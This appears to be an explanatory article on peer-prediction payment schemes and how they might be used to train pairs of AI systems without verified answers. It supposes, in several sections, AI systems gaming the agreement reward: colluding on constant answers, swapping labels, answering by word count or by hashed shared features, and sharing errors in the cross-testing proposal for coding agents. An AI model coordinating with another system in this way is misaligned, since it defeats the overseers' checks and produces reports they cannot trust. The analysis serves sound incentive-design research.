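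The designer would need to know the list of words for each image to set these points, but the game is supposed to discover that list. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding points based on current knowledge and correcting them after more people have played. Their model also can't represent players who agree on an irrelevant word, because every word on the list fits the image. Giving more points for unexpected words could increase the reward for that kind of cheating. A pair that had arranged to type "xylophone" for every picture would earn far more points per match than a pair that typed "tree" for a tree.

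### Five payments for reporting a sweet

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on whether people reach an honest or an uninformative equilibrium. Players were told that a group of children had visited a house on Halloween. Half of the houses gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other half gave them out 70% of the time, with gummy bears making up the rest. Each player privately received one sweet from the group's house and then claimed to a clown to have received one kind or the other. The instructions made clear that players could claim either kind.

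The players were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They earned $1.00 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. They couldn't talk, but they kept the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of the group's earlier claims. Four of the payment schemes depended on the players' claims. In three-player games, each player's claim was compared with that of one of the other two, chosen at random. In four-player games, each player's payment was based on the claims of all the other players.

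| Players | Reward in each round | Average reward if all are honest | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 on gummy bears, $0.10 or $0.30 for a mismatch | $0.91 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| 3 | $1.50 for any match, $0.10 for a mismatch | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 4 | $1.50 for being in a majority of three, $0.80 if all four agree | $0.90 | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split, 11% on near-random answers | None |
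| 4 | $1.50 or $0.90 for being in a majority of three, $0.15 if all four agree | $0.50 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

Gao and colleagues classified the games with a statistical model that inferred each player's strategy from the sweets they received and the claims they made. A simpler method, which looked for the point after which everyone's claims fitted one equilibrium, gave almost the same results.

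The second payment was plain output agreement, which paid the same for agreeing on either sweet. Gao and colleagues had hoped that this would make it hard for players to settle on one without talking. But 55% of the sweets were gummy bears, and that was enough to guide them. Of the players who began honestly and later switched, almost all switched to always claiming gummy bears. In the exit survey, players said they did this deliberately once they realised that the others were more likely to have gummy bears.

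The probabilities explain this switch. A player with M&M's expects a 59% chance that an honest partner has them too, so honesty pays only slightly better than lying. If the chance of being compared with someone who always claims gummy bears exceeds about 15%, claiming gummy bears pays better. For a switch in the other direction, the threshold is about 25%. In a group of three, one player who always claims gummy bears accounts for half of each other player's comparisons, well above both thresholds.

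The fifth payment was a flat $0.90 per round for people who played alone. Two-thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with only about 15% of players under the first payment. The comparison has to be between players rather than games, because a game counts as honest only if everyone in it is. If two-thirds of people were honest independently, all three members of a group would be honest in only about 30% of games.

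Gao and colleagues conclude that paying people by comparing their reports may do harm when honesty is no harder than strategic play. That seems right for this task, but people on the flat payment also couldn't see anyone else's claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of watching other players.

The two payments for groups of four made unanimous answers unattractive, and players avoided them but didn't become honest. Under the third payment, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. Gao and colleagues think many of these players may have been trying things out because they couldn't decide how to respond to such a complicated rule.

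### A rule from the game Dixit

A 2026 proposal for checking software written by AI agents also favours majorities that fall short of unanimity. Its rule comes from Dixit, a party game in which a storyteller gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players identify it. In the proposal, several coding agents each write a program from the same specification without communicating, and other agents write tests. A test counts as ideal if at least 60% of the programs, but not all of them, pass it. Ordinary software decides this by running each test 20 times on each program and recording a fail if any run fails.

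The upper limit excludes tests that any program would pass. The lower limit is meant to exclude tests that require something the specification doesn't, on the theory that independent coders are unlikely to make the same mistake. All coders must then revise their programs until they pass every accepted test.

However, if three of five coders share a mistake, a test that requires the mistake counts as ideal, and the two correct coders have to break their programs to pass it. The proposal includes the caveat that agents with the same training data may share errors, and it gives arguments for the design but no proof or experiment. Gao and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about rules that penalise unanimity, but the comparison is loose because the coders in this proposal earn nothing for splitting their votes.

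### From strangers to AI systems

Of the results from games with human players, the one closest to the case of paired AI systems is the program that played without the picture, because it was a small language model. It matched people's answers by using the statistics of earlier answers. Current language models have learned such statistics from far more text, so two of them could often agree on a plausible answer without using the details of the question.

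The ESP game's random pairing of strangers is harder to reproduce with AI systems, which may be copies of one model. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) bases its model on the idea that two users of the same AI tool are likely to get similar responses. Similar systems might settle on the same empty answer even without the record of past claims that helped Gao and colleagues' players. Systems that train together also keep the same partner, as those players did, but for much longer than the five minutes of a typical game.

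People on a fixed payment were mostly honest, probably because naming the sweet in front of them was the easiest thing to do. A fixed reward wouldn't work for training, because a language model learns nothing from getting the same reward for every answer. Giving a correct, honest answer to a hard question is also harder than naming a sweet, which adds to the incentive to give the same answer every time.

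## Can the payment be changed so that a constant answer earns nothing?

Yes, but the designer needs either more questions or more players. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved in 2005 that, with two players and a single yes/no question, any payment based only on the two answers that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes this result.

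Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, avoid this by scoring each player against all the others. Their payment makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but the designer must know the signal probabilities in advance. Training a pair of AI systems involves only two players but thousands of questions, so payments that compare answers across questions suit it better.

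### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

If two systems always say "yes", A's answer to one question matches B's answer to the same question, but it also matches B's answer to any other question. Dasgupta and Ghosh use this to tell blind agreement from the informative kind. They pay for a match on one question, then subtract a point if A's answer to a second question matches B's answer to a third. On average, each system earns

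$$\Pr[\text{match on the same question}] - \Pr[\text{match across different questions}].$$

The two honest systems that are each right 80% of the time earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. (A simplified formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh's paper gives half this amount because it drops a factor of 2.) Two systems that always say "yes" earn 1 − 1 = 0, and two that toss coins also earn 0, even if the coins are biased toward the more common answer.

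Individual payments are noisy. The honest pair earns 1 on 34% of questions, loses 1 on 16% and earns nothing on the rest. The pair needs almost 60 paid questions for its expected average to be two standard errors above zero. Shnayder and colleagues point out that this noise can be reduced by averaging over all the available pairs of different questions instead of drawing one pair. Adding 1 to every payment avoids charging players and leaves the comparison between strategies unchanged.

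The designer doesn't need to know how accurate the systems are or how common each answer is, but Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each player is right more than half the time when it makes an effort, and that the questions look alike until a player works on them. The players also mustn't know which questions the designer will use for the subtraction. Shnayder and colleagues present the questions to each player in a separate random order. Otherwise, two players could say "yes" to odd-numbered questions and "no" to even-numbered ones, and earn about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without any work.

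This payment also corrects the incentive to hide rare answers. Suppose one image in ten is objectionable. When one system receives an "objectionable" signal, an honest partner reports "objectionable" 38% of the time, compared with 26% across all images. With the subtraction, reporting "objectionable" after that signal earns 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 on average, and reporting "clean" loses 0.12. Honesty also becomes an equilibrium for the pair in which one system is right 99% of the time and the other 80%, because an "objectionable" signal for either system makes the same signal more likely for the other.

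The reward for honesty shrinks when one answer is rare. Averaged over all images, the two 80% systems earn about 0.065 here, compared with 0.18 when the answers are balanced. The reward falls to zero as one answer becomes certain.

### When there are more than two answers

With more than two possible answers, subtracting chance agreement can reward players for giving vague answers. Suppose each image shows an ape, a monkey or a leopard, and players sometimes confuse apes with monkeys. The table gives the probability of each pair of signals.

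| | B sees an ape | B sees a monkey | B sees a leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees an ape | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A sees a monkey | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A sees a leopard | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Honest players match on 80% of images and would match across different images 37.5% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.425. If both call every ape a monkey, they match on every image and would match across different images half the time, so they earn 0.5, which is more than they earn honestly even though they can partly tell apes from monkeys.

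Shnayder and colleagues' *correlated agreement* payment removes this advantage by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of signals $i$ and $j$, it uses

$$\Delta_{ij} = \Pr[A \text{ sees } i,\ B \text{ sees } j] - \Pr[A \text{ sees } i]\,\Pr[B \text{ sees } j].$$

$\Delta_{ij}$ is positive if the two signals occur together more often than chance would predict. The payment now counts reports $i$ and $j$ as a match whenever $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive, even if the reports differ. The rest of the payment rule is unchanged. In the example, "ape" and "monkey" now match each other, and honest players earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Calling every ape a monkey now earns them the same amount instead of more.

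Under this payment rule, no pair of strategies earns more than honesty, and any pair in which a player ignores its signal earns less. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee *informed truthfulness*. A pair's expected payment is the sum of $\Delta_{ij}$ over all pairs of signals that lead to matching reports. Honest players collect every positive entry and no negative one, so no strategy can do better. If one player ignores its signal, its answer is no more related to its partner's answer on the same question than on a different one. The two terms are then equal and the expected payment is zero, whatever the other player does.

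To check how often the change would matter, they used 325,523 peer grades from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions with up to five possible grades each. The condition under which exact matching strictly favours honesty held for only about a third of the questions with three grades, and for none of those with more. A student who thinks an essay deserves a 2 tends to have a peer who gives it a 2 or a 3, so adjacent grades, like apes and monkeys, tend to occur together. On about half of the questions, no two grades had the same pattern of positive and negative entries, so correlated agreement would strictly discourage students from merging grades.

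The designer has to know which entries of $\Delta$ are positive, though not how large they are. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the same requirement for making honesty a strict equilibrium, and adds that no two rows or columns of signs may be identical. A designer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the questions into two halves and use the signs estimated from each half to score the other. Players can influence the estimates by misreporting, but this hardly helps them, because the signs from honest reports already allow the highest possible payment. The drawback is that the number of questions needed, in their bound, grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from two answers to ten multiplies it by 125.

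### Paying more for matches on rare answers

Faltings and colleagues start from the frequency of each answer instead. Their *peer truth serum* uses a public estimate $R[r]$ of how often players give answer $r$. In one version, a match on $r$ pays

$$\frac{1}{R[r]} - 1,$$

and a mismatch costs 1. A player who knows nothing but the public frequencies expects to earn zero whatever it reports. In the 80% example, each answer has a frequency of 0.5, so a match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1. Honest systems average 0.68/0.50 − 1 = 0.36.

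Honesty no longer requires a player to believe that its own observation is the partner's likeliest one. It's enough that observing $o$ raises the probability of $o$ by a larger proportion than that of any other answer:

$$\frac{\Pr[o \mid o]}{\Pr[o]} > \frac{\Pr[x \mid o]}{\Pr[x]} \quad \text{for every } x \neq o.$$

Faltings and colleagues call this *self-predicting*. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the serum as a generalisation of output agreement that replaces the self-dominating condition with this one. In an earlier example, observing $z$ raised the probability of $z$ from 0.30 to 0.35 and that of $y$ from 0.40 to 0.45, so output agreement paid the player to report $y$. If the public frequencies equal her starting beliefs, the serum pays her 0.35/0.30 − 1, or about 0.17, for reporting $z$, and 0.125 for reporting $y$.

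Whether a constant answer earns nothing depends on where $R$ comes from. If the designer fixes $R$ at 0.5 in advance, two systems that always say "yes" match every time and earn 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 per question, nearly three times what honest systems earn. Always giving a rarer answer would earn even more. If the frequency of "objectionable" is fixed at 0.26, two systems that apply that label to every image earn about 2.85 per image.

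Faltings and colleagues update $R$ after every round, so matching on an answer earns less as that answer becomes more popular. Suppose the count starts at one for each answer and the next eight reports are all "yes". The frequency of "yes" is then 0.9, and another match on it earns only 0.11. But a match on "no" would earn 9, so a group could earn a lot by always choosing the rarest answer.

Faltings and colleagues accept some of this behaviour because, when players know more about the true frequencies than the public estimate reflects, over-reporting an under-represented answer moves the estimate toward the truth. They prove that the estimate eventually becomes accurate under these conditions. This is useful for measuring how many customers like a product, but not for finding the right answer to a particular question.

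For labelling, it is better to calculate $R$ from answers to similar questions in the same round. If two systems always say "yes", $R[\text{yes}] = 1$ and each earns 1/1 − 1 = 0. Faltings and colleagues say this variant is more robust to collusion. According to Shnayder and colleagues, the payment in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, by Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium if there are enough reports to estimate the frequencies.

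### Paying for shared information

All of these payments depend on how the pair's answers differ from those of two unrelated systems that say "yes" equally often. In their 2016 framework, Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck turn a measure of that difference directly into a payment. The most familiar such measure is *mutual information*,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} \Pr[a,b]\,\log_2 \frac{\Pr[a,b]}{\Pr[a]\Pr[b]},$$

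which is the number of bits that one player's report reveals about the other's. In the 80% example, the systems both say "yes" with probability 0.34 and both say "no" with probability 0.34. Each of the two kinds of mismatch has probability 0.16. All four probabilities would be 0.25 if the systems were unrelated. The mutual information is therefore

$$0.68\,\log_2\frac{0.34}{0.25} + 0.32\,\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.25} \approx 0.096 \text{ bits}.$$

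Two systems that always say "yes" share zero bits of information, because a report that never varies reveals nothing. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that Kong and Schoenebeck's approach works for any finite set of signals, however the signals depend on each other. Correlated agreement similarly pays honest systems half the total absolute difference between the actual probabilities and those expected if the reports were unrelated, which here is half of 4 × 0.09, or 0.18.

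A player can't raise its mutual information score by garbling its signal, which means reporting a scrambled or coarser version of it. The garbled report depends on the question only through the signal, so anything it reveals about the partner's answer was already in the signal. This is the *data-processing inequality*. For example, if A reverses its answer on a random 10% of questions, the pair's match rate falls from 0.68 to 0.644, and the mutual information from 0.096 to about 0.061 bits.

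Kong later proposed a payment based on the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. With two possible answers, the determinant is the probability that both say "yes" times the probability that both say "no", minus the product of the two mismatch probabilities. The honest pair gets 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, and a constant pair gets 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. Garbling multiplies the table by a table describing the player's strategy, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. A strategy's determinant is always between −1 and 1, so garbling can't increase the size of the score. If one player reverses 10% of its answers, the score is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves 0.072.

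The determinant is also easier to estimate than mutual information. If a designer calculates mutual information from ten questions, two systems that toss separate fair coins will appear to share about 0.09 bits on average, because small samples contain accidental patterns. That's almost as much as honest systems really share. A determinant score is right on average with only two questions. The pair scores 1 if both say "yes" to one question and both say "no" to the other, and −1 if they disagree on both questions in opposite directions. Otherwise it scores 0. The honest pair averages 0.18, exactly twice the true determinant. Kong's payment multiplies two such scores from separate sets of questions, so it can work with as few as four yes/no questions.

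| Payment | Both honest | Both always "yes" | Both honest, one image in ten objectionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68, but honesty is not an equilibrium |
| Same-question minus cross-question agreement | 0.18 | 0 | 0.065 |
| Peer truth serum, frequencies fixed in advance | 0.36 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Peer truth serum, frequencies from current answers | 0.36 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Mutual information | 0.096 bits | 0 | 0.019 bits |
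| Determinant | 0.09 | 0 | 0.032 |

The numbers can be compared only within each row. The rows use different units, and the designer can multiply any of these payments by a constant, so a larger number in one row than in another doesn't mean a stronger incentive.

### Why the constant answer is still an equilibrium

Waggoner and Chen proved that no payment without verification can eliminate uninformative equilibria, so these payments still have them. Suppose B always says "yes". Under the payments that subtract chance agreement, A then earns zero on average whatever it does, so it has no reason to change from "always yes". The same is true of the payments based on mutual information and the determinant. But the constant answer now pays less than honesty, so two players who can choose an equilibrium together have no reason to choose this one. Honesty can still tie with some other strategies,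 such as both players reversing every answer.

Players have more reason to give a constant answer when honest work has a cost. Suppose working out an answer costs a player the equivalent of 2 cents, and the designer pays $\beta$ cents per point. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, two honest players each earn $0.18\beta - 2$ cents per question, so honest work beats a constant answer, which earns nothing, once $\beta$ exceeds about 11. When objectionable images are rare, the threshold is about 31. Raising the payment doesn't help in plain output agreement, where honest players earn $0.68\beta - 2$ and constant players earn $\beta$.

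The cost also makes each player's effort depend on what it expects from the other. If B works with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise ignores the question, A gains from working only if

$$0.18\,\beta\,\varepsilon > 2.$$

At 20 cents a point, working is worthwhile for A only if B works at least 56% of the time. If B never works, working costs A 2 cents an answer and earns nothing. Shirking is now A's only best reply in that case, so the equilibrium in which neither player works has become strict.

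*Information Elicitation from Decentralized Crowd Without Verification* (Chen, Huang and Huang, 2023) finds a similar dependence in a model where two people split a pool of rewards if their answers match. People who don't work guess at random. If effort gives each person an 80% chance of being right, each gets on average 34% of the pool when both work and 25% when only one or neither does, so working with an idle partner brings no extra share. If two people who don't work agreed on a constant answer instead of guessing, each would get 50%.

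A penalty for long responses can discourage a language model in training from giving careful answers, much as the effort involved can discourage a human worker. If a careful answer loses more to the penalty than it gains from the agreement payment, training will favour the short answer even when the longer one is more accurate.

### The same idea as a training objective

Neural network researchers were rewarding shared information long before this literature on payments. In 1992, Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton trained two small networks on pairs of random-dot images that together contained depth information, as the views of a left and right eye do. Each network saw a different but neighbouring patch and produced a number, and neither received a correct answer. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, training increased

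$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a+b)}{\operatorname{Var}(a-b)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two outputs and Var is their variance across many images. The bottom of the fraction rewards the networks for agreeing and the top rewards them for varying from image to image. A constant output would make the bottom zero, but the top as well. Since depth was what neighbouring patches had in common, the networks learned to signal depth.

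Later work on learning from unlabelled images also rewarded both agreement and variation. For example, *Invariant Information Clustering* (Ji, Henriques and Vedaldi, 2019) trains a network to sort images into categories by maximising the mutual information between its answers to two versions of the same image. If the network put every image in one category, its answers would always agree, but their mutual information would be zero.

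Liu and Guo (2020) took the idea directly from peer prediction. In *Peer Loss Functions*, they train a classifier on labels that are sometimes wrong by treating the classifier and the labels as two players. An ordinary loss measures how badly the classifier's prediction $f(x_i)$ fits the label $\tilde{y}_i$. *Peer loss* subtracts the same measure for a mismatched pair:

$$\ell(f(x_i), \tilde{y}_i) - \ell(f(x_j), \tilde{y}_k).$$

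Here $j$ and $k$ are examples drawn at random. The subtraction removes the need to know how often the labels are wrong. In the 80% example, system A would score 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 against the truth and scores 0.18 against B, or 0.6 times as much. If A's accuracy rises to 90%, the scores become 0.40 and 0.24, again a ratio of 0.6. Random errors in B's labels shrink every score by the same factor, so the ranking of classifiers stays the same. This holds only if B's errors are unrelated to A's given the true label, which is doubtful for two similar language models.

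However, subtracting chance agreement can pay a less accurate classifier more than a more accurate one. When one image in ten is objectionable, a classifier that always says "clean" is right 90% of the time but earns nothing, while one with 80% accuracy earns a positive score. For this reason, Liu and Guo's general version lets the trainer adjust the weight of the subtracted term. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) used correlated agreement to reward participants in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data. Recent payments for language models that use the probability one model gives to another's answer are also related to mutual information.

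A trainer who wants to use the subtraction in reinforcement learning has to attach it to the right response. Suppose the trainer scores several of A's responses to one question and subtracts a number that depends only on other questions. Every response loses the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean reward then cancels the change. The model would learn exactly what it learns from plain output agreement. To make a difference, the subtracted amount must vary with the response $r$, for example

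$$\text{reward}(r) = \mathbf{1}[r = \text{B's answer}] - (\text{share of B's other answers that equal } r).$$

If B is honest and A's working points to "no", then A earns 0.18 on average by answering "no" and loses 0.18 by answering "yes". If B always says "yes", A earns zero for either answer and learns nothing from the comparison. Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem similarly requires each of a player's answers to enter the subtraction equally often, so that a player can't gain by neglecting a particular question.

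This payment works well for final answers to maths problems, because the answers to different problems rarely match. The subtraction therefore takes almost nothing from honest systems, but it still cancels everything two systems gain by answering "0" to every problem.

### Do learners reach the honest equilibrium?

Systems may not learn to be honest even when honesty pays most, because each adjusts to whatever its partner currently does. In a population model, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes found that honesty was considerably more stable under payment rules that make it the best-paid strategy, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

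In the 80% example, honesty spreads under plain output agreement only if fewer than about 26% of players always say "yes". With chance agreement subtracted, an honest player earns 0.18 times the honest share of the population, and players who always say "yes" earn zero. Honesty therefore spreads from any starting share above zero, though very slowly at first, because when 1% of players are honest, their advantage is only 0.0018 points per question. But if the effort of answering honestly costs 2 cents per answer and each point pays 20 cents, honesty spreads only if at least 56% of players are already honest.

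Frongillo and colleagues also applied this payment to their essay graders, whose threshold for "high" drifted away from 0 under output agreement. Subtracting chance agreement reverses the drift. If all graders use 0.1 as the threshold, they say "low" 52.8% of the time overall, but a grader whose signal is exactly 0.1 expects her partner to say "low" about 51.6% of the time. She therefore expects to earn slightly more by saying "high", which moves the threshold back toward 0.

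In this example, the informative threshold is stable and the constant answers are unstable, the opposite of the result for output agreement. But the designer still can't choose the threshold. If a teacher wants only the best fifth of essays marked "high", graders will drift back to marking half of them "high". Frongillo and colleagues found similar limits for Kong's determinant payment. They suggest asking graders for "low", "medium" or "high", scoring these reports with correlated agreement, and only then converting them into two categories. In their bell-curve model, this gives the designer a wider choice of stable thresholds.

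In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) study players who learn over a long series of questions. A common standard for a learning method is *no regret*, which means that over time the player does about as well on average as the best single strategy would have done in hindsight. They show that this standard alone doesn't guarantee honesty. They also prove that, under correlated agreement, players become honest if they use methods from a family that updates strategies based only on the total reward each strategy has earned so far.

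This result is encouraging for training with such payments, but it covers players who only adjust a simple rule for turning signals into reports. Training a language model also changes how it works out its answers, which changes the signals themselves.

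## Which uninformative or false agreements still pay, and do spot checks help?

Payments that compare answers across questions give two systems nothing for always saying "yes", but they still reward some other ways of agreeing. Both systems can say "yes" when they have worked out "no", and vice versa. Or both can ignore what the question asks and base their answers on something easy to see, such as whether the question has an even number of words.

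The table shows what these strategies earn in the 80% example, assuming half the questions have an even number of words and the word count is unrelated to the right answer.

| Payment | Both honest | Both swap "yes" and "no" | Both say "yes" if the word count is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Same-question minus cross-question agreement | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Peer truth serum, frequencies from current answers | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
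| Mutual information | 0.096 bits | 0.096 bits | 1 bit |
| Determinant | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

### Swapping "yes" and "no"

If both systems swap their answers, they match on the same questions as they would if both were honest, so they still earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Swapping is also an equilibrium, because if B swaps and A doesn't, they match on only 32% of questions and A earns 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18. A system can expect to earn more by swapping if it thinks its partner is more likely to swap than to be honest.

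In this example, no payment based on the reports can favour honesty over swapping. Under either strategy, both systems answer "yes" to 34% of the questions, both answer "no" to 34%, and each kind of mismatch occurs on 16%. Even extra points for matching on "yes" would reward the two strategies equally.

When one answer is rarer than the other, honest and swapped reports differ, but the designer has to know which answer should be rare to tell them apart. In the earlier image-checking example, one image in ten is objectionable. Honest systems call 26% of the images objectionable, and systems that swap their answers call 74% objectionable. In a second collection, where nine images in ten are objectionable, these figures are reversed. Honest reports on the first collection therefore have the same statistics as swapped reports on the second, and any fixed payment rule must pay them the same. A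 rule that pays honest systems more than swapping systems on the first collection will pay them less than swapping systems on the second.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove this for any number of players and any set of answers, even if players also have to predict each other's reports. In the general strategy, which they call a *permutation*, the players agree to rename the signals and then report honestly under the new names. With five possible answers, there are 119 such renamings. Two systems would be using a permutation if they both added 1 to every final answer in maths.

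*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* concludes that a designer who doesn't know the signal probabilities can at best make honesty pay more than every strategy except permutations. Later definitions keep this exception. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) lists Kong's determinant payment as "dominantly truthful", a particularly strong guarantee, but one that still only makes honesty beat strategies that aren't permutations. Under that payment, one system can swap its answers on its own without losing anything, because the swap reverses the sign of both determinant scores and leaves their product unchanged. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) also treats permutations as indistinguishable from honesty unless the designer knows more about the signals.

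Swapping is a fairly mild problem, though, because the reports still contain everything the systems worked out. The designer only has to learn whether the labels are swapped and, if so, reverse them. An honest system is right 80% of the time and one that swaps is right 20% of the time, so checking nine reports against trusted answers and going by the majority will identify the strategy with a probability of about 98%.

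Kong and Schoenebeck consider permutations unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. This seems reasonable for language models that have learned what "yes" means from ordinary text, since a system that swaps "yes" and "no" when its partner does not goes from earning 0.18 to losing 0.18 under the cross-question payment. It is less reasonable for systems that learn a shared code by training together.

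### When the designer knows which answer is common

A designer who knows the signal probabilities can sometimes set payments so that honest reports earn more than swapped ones. Kong and colleagues start from the original peer-prediction payment, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. It pays each player according to how well their report predicts another player's report.

In one example, a restaurant satisfies each customer with the same probability, which is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 80%. A satisfied customer then puts the chance that another customer is satisfied at 62%, and a dissatisfied customer puts it at 57%. Under plain output agreement, both would do best to say "satisfied". The 2005 method instead converts their reports into forecasts of 62% and 57%, and pays each customer according to how well the forecast predicts another customer's report. Many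 scoring formulas give honest forecasts the highest average payment, and Kong and colleagues choose among them to favour the honest equilibrium.

For this restaurant, their formula pays 1 for a match on "dissatisfied", 0.68 for a match on "satisfied" and nothing for a mismatch. If the others are honest, a satisfied customer earns 0.42 on average by being honest and 0.38 by lying, while a dissatisfied customer earns 0.43 by being honest and 0.39 by lying. Swapping is no longer an equilibrium, because if everyone else swaps, a dissatisfied customer earns 0.57 by saying "dissatisfied" and only 0.30 by joining in.

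Customers who always said "dissatisfied" would still earn 1, so Kong and colleagues add a fine that a player pays whenever all the other players give the same report. Players can't influence their own fine, so it doesn't change anyone's best reply, but it makes constant answers less profitable than honesty.

The fine works only if honest players rarely all agree by chance. Kong and colleagues calculate that it needs at most 30 players if the restaurant's success rate is between 50% and 90%. With two players, "all the others" means one player, whose report always agrees with itself, so honest players would pay the fine as often as idle ones. The limit Jurca and Faltings proved for pairs therefore still applies.

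Kong and colleagues' result also applies only when there are two possible answers and one is more common than the other. It compares honesty only with other equilibria. In the restaurant example, before any fines, customers who could commit to swapping would earn about 0.49 each, compared with 0.43 for honesty.

### A feature that both systems can see

Answering by word count is more damaging than swapping, because the reports contain no information about the right answer. The two systems always match on the same question and match half the time across different questions, so they earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Honest systems could equal this only by never making a mistake. If the two systems instead answer by a feature that appears in only a tenth of the questions, they earn 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, the same as honest systems, and they earn more if the feature is more evenly split.

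If B answers by word count, A's honest answers match B's no more often than chance, so A earns nothing by being honest. A does better to answer by word count too once the probability that B is doing so exceeds about 26%, the same threshold as for "always yes" under plain output agreement. Subtracting chance agreement removes the incentive to give a constant answer but leaves an equally strong incentive to use a shared feature such as word count.

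*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, by Xi Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown, develops this objection mainly for students who grade each other's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance, but judging its quality takes work. Similarly, someone could review a restaurant by its decor without eating there. In the model, each player can either make an effort to observe a *high-quality signal*, which the designer wants, or observe a *low-quality signal* without effort. For simplicity, every player sees the same low-quality signal, and it is unrelated to quality.

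The proof covers any payment rule that doesn't require knowing the signal probabilities. Suppose players could report either of two signals in equilibrium, and one pays at least as much as the other. The reports don't reveal which signal the designer wanted. If the designer wanted the one that pays less, honest work isn't the best-paid equilibrium. If the wanted signal also takes effort, the problem arises even when the two signals have identical statistics, because players can earn the same by reporting the one that takes no effort.

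Earlier guarantees avoided this problem by assuming that each player has only one signal per question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) make the same assumption in their work on language models, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium under their payment rule and that no other equilibrium pays more, but participants in their model can only report their one private answer or transform it. They don't consider participants who answer based on some unrelated feature of the question.

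A designer who suspects that systems are using a particular feature can group the questions by it and calculate chance agreement within each group. Two systems that say "yes" to every question with an even word count then earn 1 − 1 = 0 on those questions, while honest systems still earn 0.18. But this only works if the designer thinks of the feature first. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that players can turn any description into a signal to coordinate on by hashing it, or running the text through a fixed formula whose output looks random.

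Their proof shows that such equilibria exist and pay well, but not that players would find them. Two systems that can't communicate are unlikely to pick the same hashing formula. They could more plausibly coordinate on a feature such as length or polish, because a system may already use it as a rough guide when unsure of the answer.

### Spot checks with and without an agreement payment

In a spot check, the designer compares a random fraction of the reports with trusted answers, such as a teaching assistant's. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways to pay for the unchecked reports. One uses a peer-prediction payment, an idea that goes back at least to Jurca and Faltings in 2005. The other pays the same amount for every report. They prove that, for a large class of peer-prediction payments, the first method needs more checks than the second. They expected this to surprise most readers,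 since the peer payment uses extra information.

Suppose the designer checks a fraction $q$ of the reports in the 80% example and pays 1 for each checked report that is correct. Unchecked reports receive the cross-question agreement payment. Two honest systems each earn

$$0.8q + 0.18(1-q)$$

on average. Two systems that answer by word count are right half the time, so they earn $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$ whatever $q$ is. Honesty pays more only if $0.62q > 0.32$, so the designer has to check more than about 52% of the reports.

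Even then, neither system has a reason to stop using the word count while the other continues. If B keeps using it, A earns $0.8q$ by being honest and 0.5 by also using the word count, so A gains from honesty only when $q$ exceeds 0.625.

With a flat payment $W$ for unchecked reports, an honest system earns $0.8q + W(1-q)$ and one that uses the word count earns $0.5q + W(1-q)$. Honesty pays more for any $q$ above zero, whatever the partner does. This makes it a *dominant strategy*, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium.

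Effort changes these figures. If the effort of working out an honest answer is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, honesty is the better strategy under the flat payment only when $0.3q > 0.1$, that is, when the designer checks more than a third of the reports. The table gives the fraction of reports the designer has to check in each case. Where there is no shared feature, honesty is compared with always saying "yes".

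| Situation | Agreement payment: joint honesty pays more | Agreement payment: a system gains by becoming honest alone | Flat payment: honesty pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature, no effort cost | Above 0.52 | Above 0.63 | Above 0 |
| Shared feature, honesty costs 0.1 | Above 0.68 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.33 |
| No shared feature, honesty costs 0.1 | No checks needed | Above 0.33 | Above 0.33 |

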